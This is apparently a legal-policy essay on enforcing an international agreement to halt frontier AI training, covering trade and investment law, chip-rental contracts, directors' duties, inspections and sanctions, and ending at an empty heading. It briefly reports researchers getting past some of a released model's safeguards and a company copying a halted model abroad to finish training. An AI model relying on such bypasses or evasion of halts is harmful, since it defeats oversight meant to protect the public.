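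Article XX also prohibits arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. The United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others, and had in effect demanded that exporting countries copy its own programme. It then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and tried to negotiate a wider agreement, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. An AI agreement should likewise let B buy chips without joining if B accepts equivalent monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join. That is a sensible bargaining tactic, but B could use it as evidence that the embargo was meant to force B to join.

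### The security exceptions

GATT Article XXI, reproduced in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph covers obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution on chips would remove most of the difficulty under GATT.

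No WTO panel interpreted this article until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019. Russia had restricted road and rail transit of Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that only Russia could judge its own security interests and that the panel therefore had no jurisdiction. Ukraine replied that listing particular situations would have been pointless if a member had total discretion.

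The panel held that it could review Russia's use of the exception (Mayer Brown, *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia*, 2019). It treated the existence of an emergency as an objective question, and its definition included armed conflict and "heightened tension or crisis" (quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The Russia*, 2019). Once an emergency was established, Russia had wide discretion over its response, and its measures needed only a plausible link to the emergency. Russia won under this standard, which Mayer Brown calls relatively lax.

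Later panels kept this approach but did not always accept that there was an emergency or that the measures were connected to it. In 2020 a panel agreed that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar was an emergency. It found that the exception covered measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute a pirate channel, because that had nothing to do with ending contact with Qatar. In 2022, panels rejected the American argument that global excess steel capacity justified tariffs on national-security grounds.

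The danger of AI by itself fits this exception poorly, because the emergency has to be in international relations. If B were openly racing to build a system that the agreement banned, and other states were threatening a response, A could probably refuse it chips. A would have a much weaker case if B were peaceful and just hadn't ratified the agreement. The exception for military supplies would apply to chips bound for armed forces but not to most civilian sales. China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, but no panel is known to have ruled on them.

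The United States has largely avoided these limits. According to Herman (2026), the Trump administration has ignored the 2022 ruling. A losing member can also block a panel report by appealing, because the Appellate Body has lacked a quorum to hear appeals since December 2019. Some members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them.

USMCA has a broader security clause. Article 32.2 allows a party to take measures it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, without requiring an emergency (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions and General Provisions*, 2023). It also covers measures a party considers necessary to fulfil its obligations on international peace or security, which need not come from the UN Charter. A could argue that a halt order under the AI agreement creates such an obligation. If their treaty had this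 clause, B would be unlikely to win a dispute over the halt, the code or the chips unless A had plainly acted in bad faith.

### The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required parties to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later to stop exporting to them. It exempted any non-party that a meeting of the parties found to be in full compliance with the protocol's limits. This exemption largely answers the objection in the shrimp case, because a country could keep trading without joining if it met the limits. The MIRI drafts have no equivalent exemption. They only presume denial, and do not specify what a non-party would have to do to overcome that presumption.

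No state brought a GATT or WTO case against these restrictions, and by 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol. An AI agreement might not have the same result. Industry developed substitutes for most uses of the ozone-damaging chemicals, but a country without access to advanced chips would have no comparable way to train large models. B would therefore lose more by staying outside the agreement, which would give it more reason both to join and to sue.

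The parties could also ask the WTO for a waiver. Governments did this for the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups out of trade. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants, and in 2003 the WTO waived the relevant GATT rules for them. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of WTO members, although in practice they seek consensus. That support would be hard to get, but a waiver would also protect the embargo from WTO claims by members that had not joined the AI agreement.

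### What investors can claim

In an arbitration against A, the developer's owner would probably rely on two protections.

A state can expropriate an investment indirectly, without taking legal title, by depriving the investor of substantially all of the investment's value or of control over it. The state must then pay compensation, even if it acted for a good reason. Under many newer treaties, non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest is rarely an indirect expropriation.

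Fair and equitable treatment is a vaguer standard. Tribunals have used it against arbitrary decisions, unfair procedures and broken assurances that an investor had relied on. In most cases, an investor cannot expect the law to stay the same.

A stabilisation clause changes that, because in it the government promises an investor that it will not apply certain later laws to a project, or will pay for their effects. Such clauses are common in mining and energy contracts, and a government competing to attract a $10 billion training project might offer one. In 2008 a tribunal ordered Peru to pay Duke Energy about $18 million for breaking a promise of stable tax treatment. If A had promised the developer uninterrupted operation, the AI agreement would not cancel that promise.

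A treaty exception does not always excuse a state from paying compensation. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, a Canadian company challenged restrictions on gold mining in a high-altitude wetland. The trade agreement between Canada and Colombia had an exception for environmental measures, and both governments argued that no compensation was due if it applied. In 2021 the tribunal held that Colombia could adopt such measures but still had to compensate an investor for a breach. It awarded nothing in 2024 because Eco Oro had not proved its loss, but another tribunal could read an exception in A's treaties the same way. Any clause that permits halt orders should therefore also state that A owes no compensation for a lawful one.

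USMCA allows limited investor arbitration between the United States and Mexico but none involving Canada, so a Canadian owner of an American developer would have to sue in American courts or persuade the Canadian government to bring a complaint. USMCA's security clause covers the investment chapter, but its general exceptions for health do not.

### Philip Morris v. Uruguay

The closest precedent for the halt order is a claim that Philip Morris brought against Uruguay in 2010 under the country's investment treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay had increased the required size of health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of each cigarette packet. It had also limited each brand to one variety, because smokers might think that a "light" or "gold" version was safer, and Philip Morris had to withdraw more than half the varieties it sold there. The company eventually sought about $22 million.

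Uruguay had joined the World Health Organization's tobacco-control treaty in 2004. Switzerland had signed it but never ratified it, so Switzerland was in much the same position as B, and the treaty could not reduce the rights of Swiss investors. But the treaty did help Uruguay as evidence that its measures were reasonable. The tribunal held that a country with limited resources could rely on the research behind the treaty and its guidelines without repeating the studies. The treaty did not specifically require the one-variety rule, and its recommended minimum for warnings was only 50%.

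The tribunal dismissed every claim in July 2016. It found no expropriation, because the company's business in Uruguay had kept most of its value. It also found no unfair treatment, because the rules were not arbitrary and Uruguay had never promised to leave tobacco regulation unchanged. One of the three arbitrators dissented because he thought the one-variety rule was arbitrary and objected to the conduct of Uruguay's courts.

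Uruguay took six years to win its case against Philip Morris and spent about $10.3 million on its defence. The company had to repay $7 million of that and cover the tribunal's costs. Bloomberg Philanthropies, an American foundation, helped fund the defence. A smaller state that expected such a case might hesitate to carry out a halt, so the agency should be ready to help with legal costs.

The AI agreement could support A in the same way, but probably less strongly. Decades of published research linked smoking to disease, whereas a halt order might depend on one confidential test of one model. If the tribunal could not see the result, it would have to rely on the agency's account. The agreement should therefore require the agency to give arbitrators its evidence under confidentiality rules.

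### EU governments and investment tribunals

EU governments have spent years trying to stop investors from one member state taking another member state to arbitration. Serious efforts began with a case brought by Achmea, a Dutch insurer. In 2012 a tribunal ordered Slovakia to pay Achmea €22.1 million under a 1991 treaty for restricting the profits of private health insurers. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that the treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law, because arbitrators might decide questions of EU law without being able to refer them to the court. A German court then annulled the award. In 2020, 23 member states agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves, including the clauses that would have protected existing investments for years after the treaties ended.

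The Energy Charter Treaty was harder to deal with because it has many parties outside the EU. *Komstroy* (2021) was a dispute between a Ukrainian company's successor and Moldova, but the Court of Justice also said that the treaty's arbitration clause did not apply between an EU investor and an EU state. In June 2024 the EU and every member state except Hungary settled the text of an agreement confirming that reading. They said the clause had never applied to such disputes.

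Most arbitrators disagreed. Their authority came from the Energy Charter Treaty, which had no disconnection clause for EU members, and they did not accept that EU law could take away the consent to arbitration that states had given in that treaty. Some also relied on Article 16, which preserves whichever rule favours the investor. In a rare exception, the tribunal in *Green Power v. Spain* found in 2022 that it had no jurisdiction. It applied EU law because the arbitration had its legal seat in Stockholm.

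Spain has lost more than twenty cases over its cuts to renewable energy subsidies and has resisted paying most of the awards. As of 2026, investors' chances of collecting still depended largely on where they tried. The European Commission decided in March 2025 that paying the *Antin* award, about €101 million to two investors, would be illegal state aid. Outside the EU, Australia's High Court in 2023 and appeals courts in England and Washington in 2024 rejected Spain's claims of immunity. Those rulings let investors continue their cases, but investors still have to find Spanish assets that a court will let them seize.

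Almost all the EU governments agreed with one another, and they had a court whose rulings bound them all, advantages that A would lack. Even so, they could not make arbitrators accept a priority rule from outside the treaty that created the tribunal. A priority clause in the AI agreement would also come from outside the investment treaty, so it might fail even against an investor from C, although C had accepted the clause.

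The parties should therefore change the investment treaties themselves. A and C could amend theirs to exclude claims over lawful halt orders from arbitration, for existing investments as well as new ones. They should make the change before a dispute arises, because a tribunal may refuse to let states withdraw their consent to arbitration after an investor has filed a claim. A would still need B's agreement to change its treaty with B.

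### The claim of the developer's owner

Whether the owner from B would win depends on facts that the example has left open. Assume the following:

- The treaty between A and B protects investors against expropriation and unfair treatment and lets them go to arbitration. It has no exception that covers the halt.
- A had joined the agreement and published its law on halts before the owner invested, and gave no promise of uninterrupted operation.
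- The agency acted on a test that showed a dangerous capability, and the tribunal can examine the result.
- A would have treated a domestic developer the same way. The developer could challenge the order in court, and training may resume after 90 days.

On these facts, the owner should lose. The expropriation claim is weak because the owner keeps its company, the code and the partly trained model, and the developer can use the chips for other work. In *S.D. Myers*, the NAFTA case on waste exports, the tribunal found that Canada's 16-month border closure was not an expropriation because it only delayed an opportunity. Ninety days is much shorter, though a delay can be more costly when rival models improve every few months.

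The claim of unfair treatment is stronger but should also fail, because the owner invested knowing that A could order a halt, and A had evidence and followed a fair procedure. As with tobacco, the AI agreement would help show that A's decision was reasonable, even though it does not bind B. The code inspection would not change the result if A's regulator kept the secrets safe.

The owner would have a much better case if A had halted only foreign developers or signed a stabilisation clause, or if the agency refused to show the tribunal any evidence. If the developer recovered half of the $493 million rent by using the chips for other work, the loss would be about $247 million before interest and any lost profits. Lost profits would be hard to prove because the model's training was unfinished.

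If the owner lost, B could still bring its own claim under the trade chapters. The default rules were applied to the halt on the assumption that A had made an unconditional promise to let B's companies operate without interruption, and the owner's defeat would not settle whether A had broken that promise.

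## Developers' contracts

The developer still has to deal with the company that rents it chips, whatever State A owes State B or B's investor. That company has done nothing wrong, and whether it is owed rent for the 90 days depends on its contract with the developer, which neither State A nor the agency signed.

### From the agency's order to the contract

A halt order reaches the contract in five steps:

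1. The agency orders the halt, and the agreement obliges A to carry it out.
2. A's implementing law gives an official the power to stop a training run.
3. The official orders the developer to stop.
4. Continuing the run is now unlawful in A.
5. The terms of each contract, and the law that governs it, determine whether anyone may stop performing, end the contract or claim damages.

A has little control over the fifth step, because the developer and the chip owner chose English law. If Britain also joined the agreement, it could pass a law on halted contracts that English courts would have to apply. If it did not join, the courts would use their ordinary contract rules.

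The order prohibits only training the model. The chip owner can still provide working chips, and the developer can still pay for them. Most legal excuses protect a party that cannot perform its own duty, so they do little to release the developer from paying rent on the chips. They would help more with its promises to customers. If the developer had agreed to give a bank access to the new model by a certain date, the halt would prevent it from keeping that promise.

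An order to the data centre to switch off its chips, by contrast, would stop the owner from providing the service. The developer would then have a good argument for withholding rent, unless the contract made rent payable even when the chips were off. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It* requires AI hardware to be off whenever the agency cannot verify that nobody is using it for prohibited training. Drafters should choose deliberately between stopping a run and switching off the hardware, because the choice could shift $493 million between the developer and the data centre's owner.

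### Excuses for not performing

A force majeure clause excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. English law has no general rule of this kind, so the developer has only the protection its clause provides. GeoReport's *14. Force Majeure*, a typical short clause from a small vendor's standard terms, includes "government actions" among the excusing events and lets either party end the affected services after 30 days.

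Even this broad clause might not excuse the developer from paying rent, because it covers failures "caused by" the event, and a halt does not stop the developer from sending the money. Large contracts often exclude payment obligations from such clauses.

A change-in-law clause sets out who bears the cost when new legislation makes a contract more expensive or impossible to perform. These clauses usually cover only changes made after the contract is signed. Suppose A passes its law on halts in 2028, the developer rents the chips in 2030 and the order arrives in 2032. The chip owner could argue that the law has not changed since the contract was signed. A developer that wants protection should therefore make sure the clause explicitly covers halt orders.

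If no clause applies, English law may still end a contract under the doctrine of frustration, when an unforeseen event makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. Judges rarely find this. In *National Carriers v Panalpina* (1981), the House of Lords held that a tenant still owed rent on a warehouse even though a council had closed the only road to it for about 20 months of a ten-year lease. In 2022, the Court of Appeal rejected similar arguments from cinema operators and held that they owed rent for periods when Covid rules had closed their cinemas. Ninety days is only about 5% of a five-year contract, and the developer would be allowed to use the chips for other work throughout.

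Under the related American doctrine of impracticability, a government order, domestic or foreign, can generally excuse a party from performing a contract, but only if the order makes that party's own performance impracticable. American commercial law is stricter about equipment leases provided by a financier. Once a business accepts the equipment, it normally has to keep paying whatever happens, which lawyers call a "hell or high water" obligation.

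### Illegality where the contract is performed

English courts will not usually order a party to do something that is illegal in the country where it has to be done. The leading case is *Ralli Bros* (1920). A ship carried jute from Calcutta to Barcelona under a contract governed by English law, with part of the freight payable in Barcelona. By the time the ship arrived, Spanish law had capped freight on jute well below the agreed rate. The Court of Appeal refused to order payment of the excess because paying it in Barcelona would have broken Spanish law.

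The case suggests that A could help the developer by passing a statute that caps the rent on halted chips, even at zero. If the rent was payable in A, an English court would probably refuse to enforce payment of any rent above the cap.

Chip owners could easily avoid this by requiring payment in London. The *Ralli Bros* rule does not apply merely because the law of a company's home country forbids it to perform a contract. When President Reagan froze Libyan assets in 1986, Bankers Trust, a New York bank, refused to repay a Libyan bank about $292 million. In 1987 an English judge ordered Bankers Trust to pay, because it could do so in London, where the freeze had no force.

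A second route is the Rome I Regulation, which sets the EU's rules on which law governs a contract and which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Article 9(3) allows, but does not require, a court to give effect to certain mandatory rules of the country where the contract is performed, if those rules make performance unlawful. The court must consider the rules' purpose and the consequences of applying them. It would be more sympathetic to a safety order under a widely ratified agreement than to a rent cap that only moved a loss from one company to another.

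The EU's Court of Justice has also let courts consider foreign rules that they cannot apply under that article. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), Greece had cut the pay of a teacher at a Greek state school in Nuremberg. The court held that German judges could not apply the Greek cuts as binding rules, since he worked in Germany, but could take them into account as facts if the law governing his contract allowed it. A developer could use the same argument in an EU court if its contract was to be performed outside A, but it would still need a doctrine of contract law that made those facts legally relevant.

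### What developers have promised to pay

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing describe a developer's commitments in unusual detail. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a September 2026 Reuters report published by CNA, describes the company's plans to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About 80% of that spending is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

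That 80% comes from commitments involving four suppliers, which total roughly $414 billion. Anthropic has promised Google at least $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion, and it has equipment leases connected with Broadcom worth about $161.2 billion. The Google and Amazon commitments are take-or-pay, meaning that Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less than it promised to buy. Microsoft's contract ends early only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and the Broadcom leases end early only if one side defaults.

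Most of the rest, up to $84.5 billion for capacity from Elon Musk's xAI, can largely be cancelled on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the price of an agreement with xAI's owner, SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month. The right to cancel would not help Anthropic in a 90-day halt, because even if it gave notice on the first day, it would owe $3.75 billion for the notice period, which would end when the halt did.

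The total has since grown, partly because later filings count payments up to 2045. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports a total of $900.9 billion in the filing of 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Payments for that year average about $17 billion every 90 days, roughly equal to Anthropic's revenue for its latest quarter, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

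The commitments in the filing of 2 November then totalled $895.4 billion. Of that, agreements worth $213.8 billion carried termination rights or depended on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The rest, about three-quarters of the total, had no such qualification.

OpenAI's commitments are also very large, but the public figures are harder to compare. CNA cites the $500 billion Stargate project, whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a figure that doesn't separate binding contracts from plans.

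An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that Anthropic's commitments give it a powerful incentive to oppose any pause, even one its own safety researchers recommend. It calls for a legal power to pause training "that no take-or-pay contract can override". Contracts already cannot override a lawful order to stop, since the chip owner has no right to insist that the developer break the law. The incentive is the more serious problem, because a developer that owes the same rent whether or not it trains will lobby against halts, challenge them in court and try to keep each one short.

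### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government overrode many of Anthropic's customer contracts within hours, without a treaty. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both used the same underlying model.

Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

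The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 did not cover American users. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and a second model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers, complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and maintained that other public models could find the same software flaws.

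Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government on a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

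Customers seem to have borne much of the burden. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access to July 19 Amid User Backlash*, the order cut short an introductory offer for subscribers after three days. When the model came back, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own products had to find a substitute. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check what they had promised their own customers before switching models.

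Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the United States on 23 June. The company employs developers in Canada, so the order applied directly to some of its users. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm to its business "existential" and asked a judge to cancel the order.

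Legion sued the government, not Anthropic. Its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, states that Anthropic "took no independent action" and complied under threat of enforcement. Anthropic's standard terms would have made a claim against the company difficult anyway. The terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, let Anthropic suspend the service if the law prohibits it or would make it materially more expensive to provide. Anthropic is then not liable for the customer's losses, including lost profits. Another clause lets it end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service.

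A customer with only American users would have had a better argument, because the order did not prohibit Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic could reply that checking everyone's nationality would have been impossible at short notice, or at least expensive enough to meet the clause's test on cost. No court is known to have ruled on that point.

Anthropic does not appear to have had similar protection against its suppliers. Its commitments to Google and Amazon had started in April and May, so it still owed the minimum payments during the shutdown. It could presumably use any computing power it had set aside for the two models for its other models and for research.

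The episode shows how quickly a government can interfere with private contracts when the company is on its territory. It also suggests that a developer will obey an order before contesting it, even when the order's legal basis is weak. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented. Rasser considers it unsettled whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export, since the software never leaves the country.

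The US order to Anthropic is much weaker evidence for the power of a treaty. The United States was acting for its own security under its own statutes. If Britain or an international agency had sent the same letter, Anthropic would have had no duty under American law to obey. The order also restricted access to finished models, so Anthropic remained free to train new ones.

A halt law should address the risk, exposed by the case, that a court later annuls an order and people who lost money because of it claim that the company did not have to comply. American law on the sale of goods already protects a seller that follows a government order in good faith, even if the order proves invalid. A's law could give the same protection to a developer that obeys a halt.

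### Voiding terms and barring claims

An agreement can also require states to change the effect of contracts directly. The draft agreement from If Anyone Builds It would void contractual limits on whistleblowers' disclosures. The clause covers employees, contractors, suppliers and others who in good faith give the agency or a party to the agreement credible information about violations or a serious risk of human extinction, but it does not cover leaks to newspapers.

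The clause would need national law behind it, and some countries already have similar statutes. Since 1999, British law has voided contract terms that stop workers from making certain disclosures in the public interest. Parliaments can accept such laws fairly easily because a company loses only its power to silence someone. A clause that voided the developer's rent would cost the chip owner $493 million, and the owner might well claim compensation from the state.

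A better model for commercial contracts is Article VIII(2)(b) of the treaty that created the International Monetary Fund. It makes "exchange contracts" unenforceable in every member state if they involve a member's currency and violate currency controls that the treaty permits that member to impose. An AI agreement could likewise make contracts for prohibited training unenforceable in every country that joined, whatever law the companies had chosen to govern them. Courts might still read such a provision narrowly, as the English Court of Appeal read Article VIII(2)(b) in 1976. It held that "exchange contracts" meant only contracts to exchange currencies, so an Italian who had traded metals in London without the permission required by Italian currency law had to pay his losses.

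Another technique is to bar claims, as the Security Council did after the Gulf War. Paragraph 29 of resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, required all states to ensure that neither Iraq's government nor anyone in Iraq could bring a claim over a contract that the UN sanctions had affected. A European company that had stopped a delivery to Baghdad therefore did not have to fear a lawsuit when the sanctions ended. The European Economic Community put the ban into a regulation in 1992, and in 2001 the House of Lords held that the ban was permanent.

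The ban on claims protected companies that had obeyed the sanctions only from claims by the Iraqi side. It did not cancel debts between two companies outside Iraq. The same ban in an AI agreement would stop the developer from suing a chip owner that had refused to run the prohibited training, but would not stop the chip owner from claiming rent from the developer.

The drafters could write a broader ban that protects anyone who obeys a halt order from claims for damages. This would help the developer if a customer sued over the late model. The ban should probably not cover ordinary debts, because the chip owner that kept its chips ready has done what it agreed to do.

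### Who pays for the 90 days

Assume that three years of the five-year contract remain when the halt order arrives, so the developer still owes $6 billion. The table shows who would bear the $493 million in rent for the 90 days under three invented clauses, if nobody finds another use for the chips.

| Clause | Cost to the developer | Cost to the chip owner |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay: rent is due whether or not the developer uses the chips | $493 million | None |
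| Suspension: no rent is due during a government halt, and either party may leave after 30 days | None | $493 million, or up to $6 billion if the developer leaves |
| Halt orders count as a change in law, and the parties share the cost equally | About $247 million | About $247 million |

A developer could lose little money under a take-or-pay contract, even though such contracts seem the worst for it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic manages its computing power as one shared pool and has consistently had more demand from customers than it could serve. A developer in that position could switch its chips from training to serving paying customers within days. It would still lose time on the new model, which may matter more to it than the rent on the chips.

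The suspension clause removes the developer's reason to look for other work for the chips, so it should at least require the developer to pay for any it goes on using. The right to leave after 30 days is more dangerous. If chip prices have fallen since the parties signed, the developer could use a short halt to escape the contract and rent the same capacity elsewhere for less.

Some owners could use the chips themselves. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at one of the sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic, according to the filing that Willison (2026) quotes. A company that had borrowed to buy the chips and had only one customer would be in more trouble.

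Some lenders already demand guarantees against default. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which a new company buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. If $1 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $500 million, Broadcom would pay $225 million and the lenders would still be $275 million short. A 90-day halt should not cause a default by itself, but lenders would probably charge more to finance a contract that allowed rent payments to stop.

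Sharing the cost seems the fairest of the three options, and it gives both companies a reason to find another use for the chips. The parties could also suspend the rent and add 90 days to the end of the contract. The owner would then receive its $493 million three years late, which at 8% interest would cost it about $100 million. New contracts for frontier training could be required to include a clause of this kind. Existing contracts would keep their terms unless a statute changed them, though a compensation fund could cover part of the loss.

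### Directors and shareholders

A company's directors have little choice but to obey a binding halt order. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may not knowingly make the company break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine. Shareholders who sued them for obeying a valid order would almost certainly lose.

Directors have a harder decision when the request isn't binding, for instance when a minister asks the developer to stop voluntarily because A has not yet passed its law. Delaware courts generally respect decisions that directors make in good faith, on good information and without a personal interest. A board could reasonably conclude that a pause would protect the company from lawsuits or stricter regulation. It would be unwise for the board to say that shareholders' interests did not matter, because in 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against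 Craigslist directors who had put the company's community mission ahead of its value to shareholders.

Anthropic has more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its mission against shareholder returns, as PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) notes. Its stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This makes a voluntary pause easier to defend but does not require one. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue a Delaware board for striking the wrong balance. Under the structure Observer describes, Anthropic's founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust would elect most of the board, so outside shareholders could not easily replace directors for pausing or refusing to pause.

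In the example, the company from B is the developer's only owner and could dismiss the developer's directors for stopping the run. Their successors would face the same order and penalties in A. But the parent company's directors are in B, where no law requires a halt. If A has not prohibited the export of the partly trained model, they could have it copied to a data centre in B and finish the training there.

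## Enforcing the agreement against states and developers

A priority clause would not stop the developer's parent company from copying the model to State B and finishing the training there. Precedence determines which obligation a state should perform, but states sometimes ignore obligations even when nobody disputes their rank. North Korea, for example, has tested nuclear weapons five times since the UN Security Council first ordered it to stop in October 2006, although the Council's binding resolutions prevail over other treaties under Article 103 of the Charter.

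An agency needs ways to detect breaches and to penalize or prevent them. If it orders a halt to a training run, those methods must work before the run finishes.

### Reporting and inspection

The draft from If Anyone Builds It requires each party to give the agency a register of its large chip clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. At declared sites, the agency may post inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work on its own machines.

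The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The country must grant access within 24 hours of the agency's request, and officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But a majority of the agency's council must first approve the inspection, and the country must accept the inspectors. A government hiding a site could spend days objecting to proposed inspectors, unless it had already accepted a list of them.

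The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires consensus in the council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger here because it excludes the inspected state from the vote. To compensate, the draft lets the two powers use their own intelligence services for verification and see everything that the agreement's technical body receives. This may reassure the United States and China, but it does little for the other parties.

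Both drafts allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, uses this episode to explain why AI inspections would be contentious. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and a military programme, so an inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Restricting what the inspector sees would leave the other side less sure of compliance. The article recommends monitoring systems that let the inspected party check what inspectors collected and kept, but its writer says it is conjecture whether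 such systems could withstand a hostile state.

Inspectors could check a halt order more easily, because they would know where the run was and would only need to find out whether it had stopped. Power readings alone would not be enough, since the developer may lawfully use the same chips to serve customers.

Detection also does not guarantee compliance. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites after finding signs of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

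### Loss of treaty rights

An agency can punish a member by suspending its rights. In April 2020, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the organisation's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made them. Syria did not do so, and on 21 April 2021 the member states voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office in the organisation.

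Syria remained bound by all its duties under the convention during its suspension. This is sensible, because releasing a state from its duties would reward the breach. But Bashar al-Assad's government did not become more cooperative, and inspectors gained much better access only after he fell in December 2024. The suspension also came four years after the attacks and a year after the finding.

State A would probably care little about losing its vote in the AI agency and much more about losing its right to buy advanced chips from other parties. The two founding powers in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have little to fear from either penalty, because each could block the decision to impose it.

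### The Security Council and sanctions on Iran

An agency can also refer a breach to the Security Council. The chemical-weapons convention provides for this in particularly serious cases, and Scher and colleagues expect their agreement's council to be able to do the same. A permanent member could veto any action by the Security Council, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto.

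Security Council resolution 2231 ended earlier UN sanctions on Iran but allowed any state participating in the nuclear deal to report "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions, whereas a veto would normally block them.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger this procedure in 2020. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, used the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York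 time.

Iran, Russia and China rejected this, arguing that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and had skipped its dispute procedure. In October they declared that resolution 2231 had expired, along with all its restrictions. The EU and Britain had already restored their own sanctions. Governments therefore disagree about both whether the UN sanctions exist and whether to enforce them. In November the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran responded by ending an inspection arrangement it had made in September.

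A Council resolution on frontier AI could use the same technique, with sanctions that took effect automatically 30 days after the agency reported a breach. The resolution should say exactly who may trigger the sanctions and let a court or another independent body settle any dispute about the trigger. Russia and China would be reluctant to give up their veto like this again. The United States probably would be too, because it would have the most training runs to protect.

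### Countermeasures

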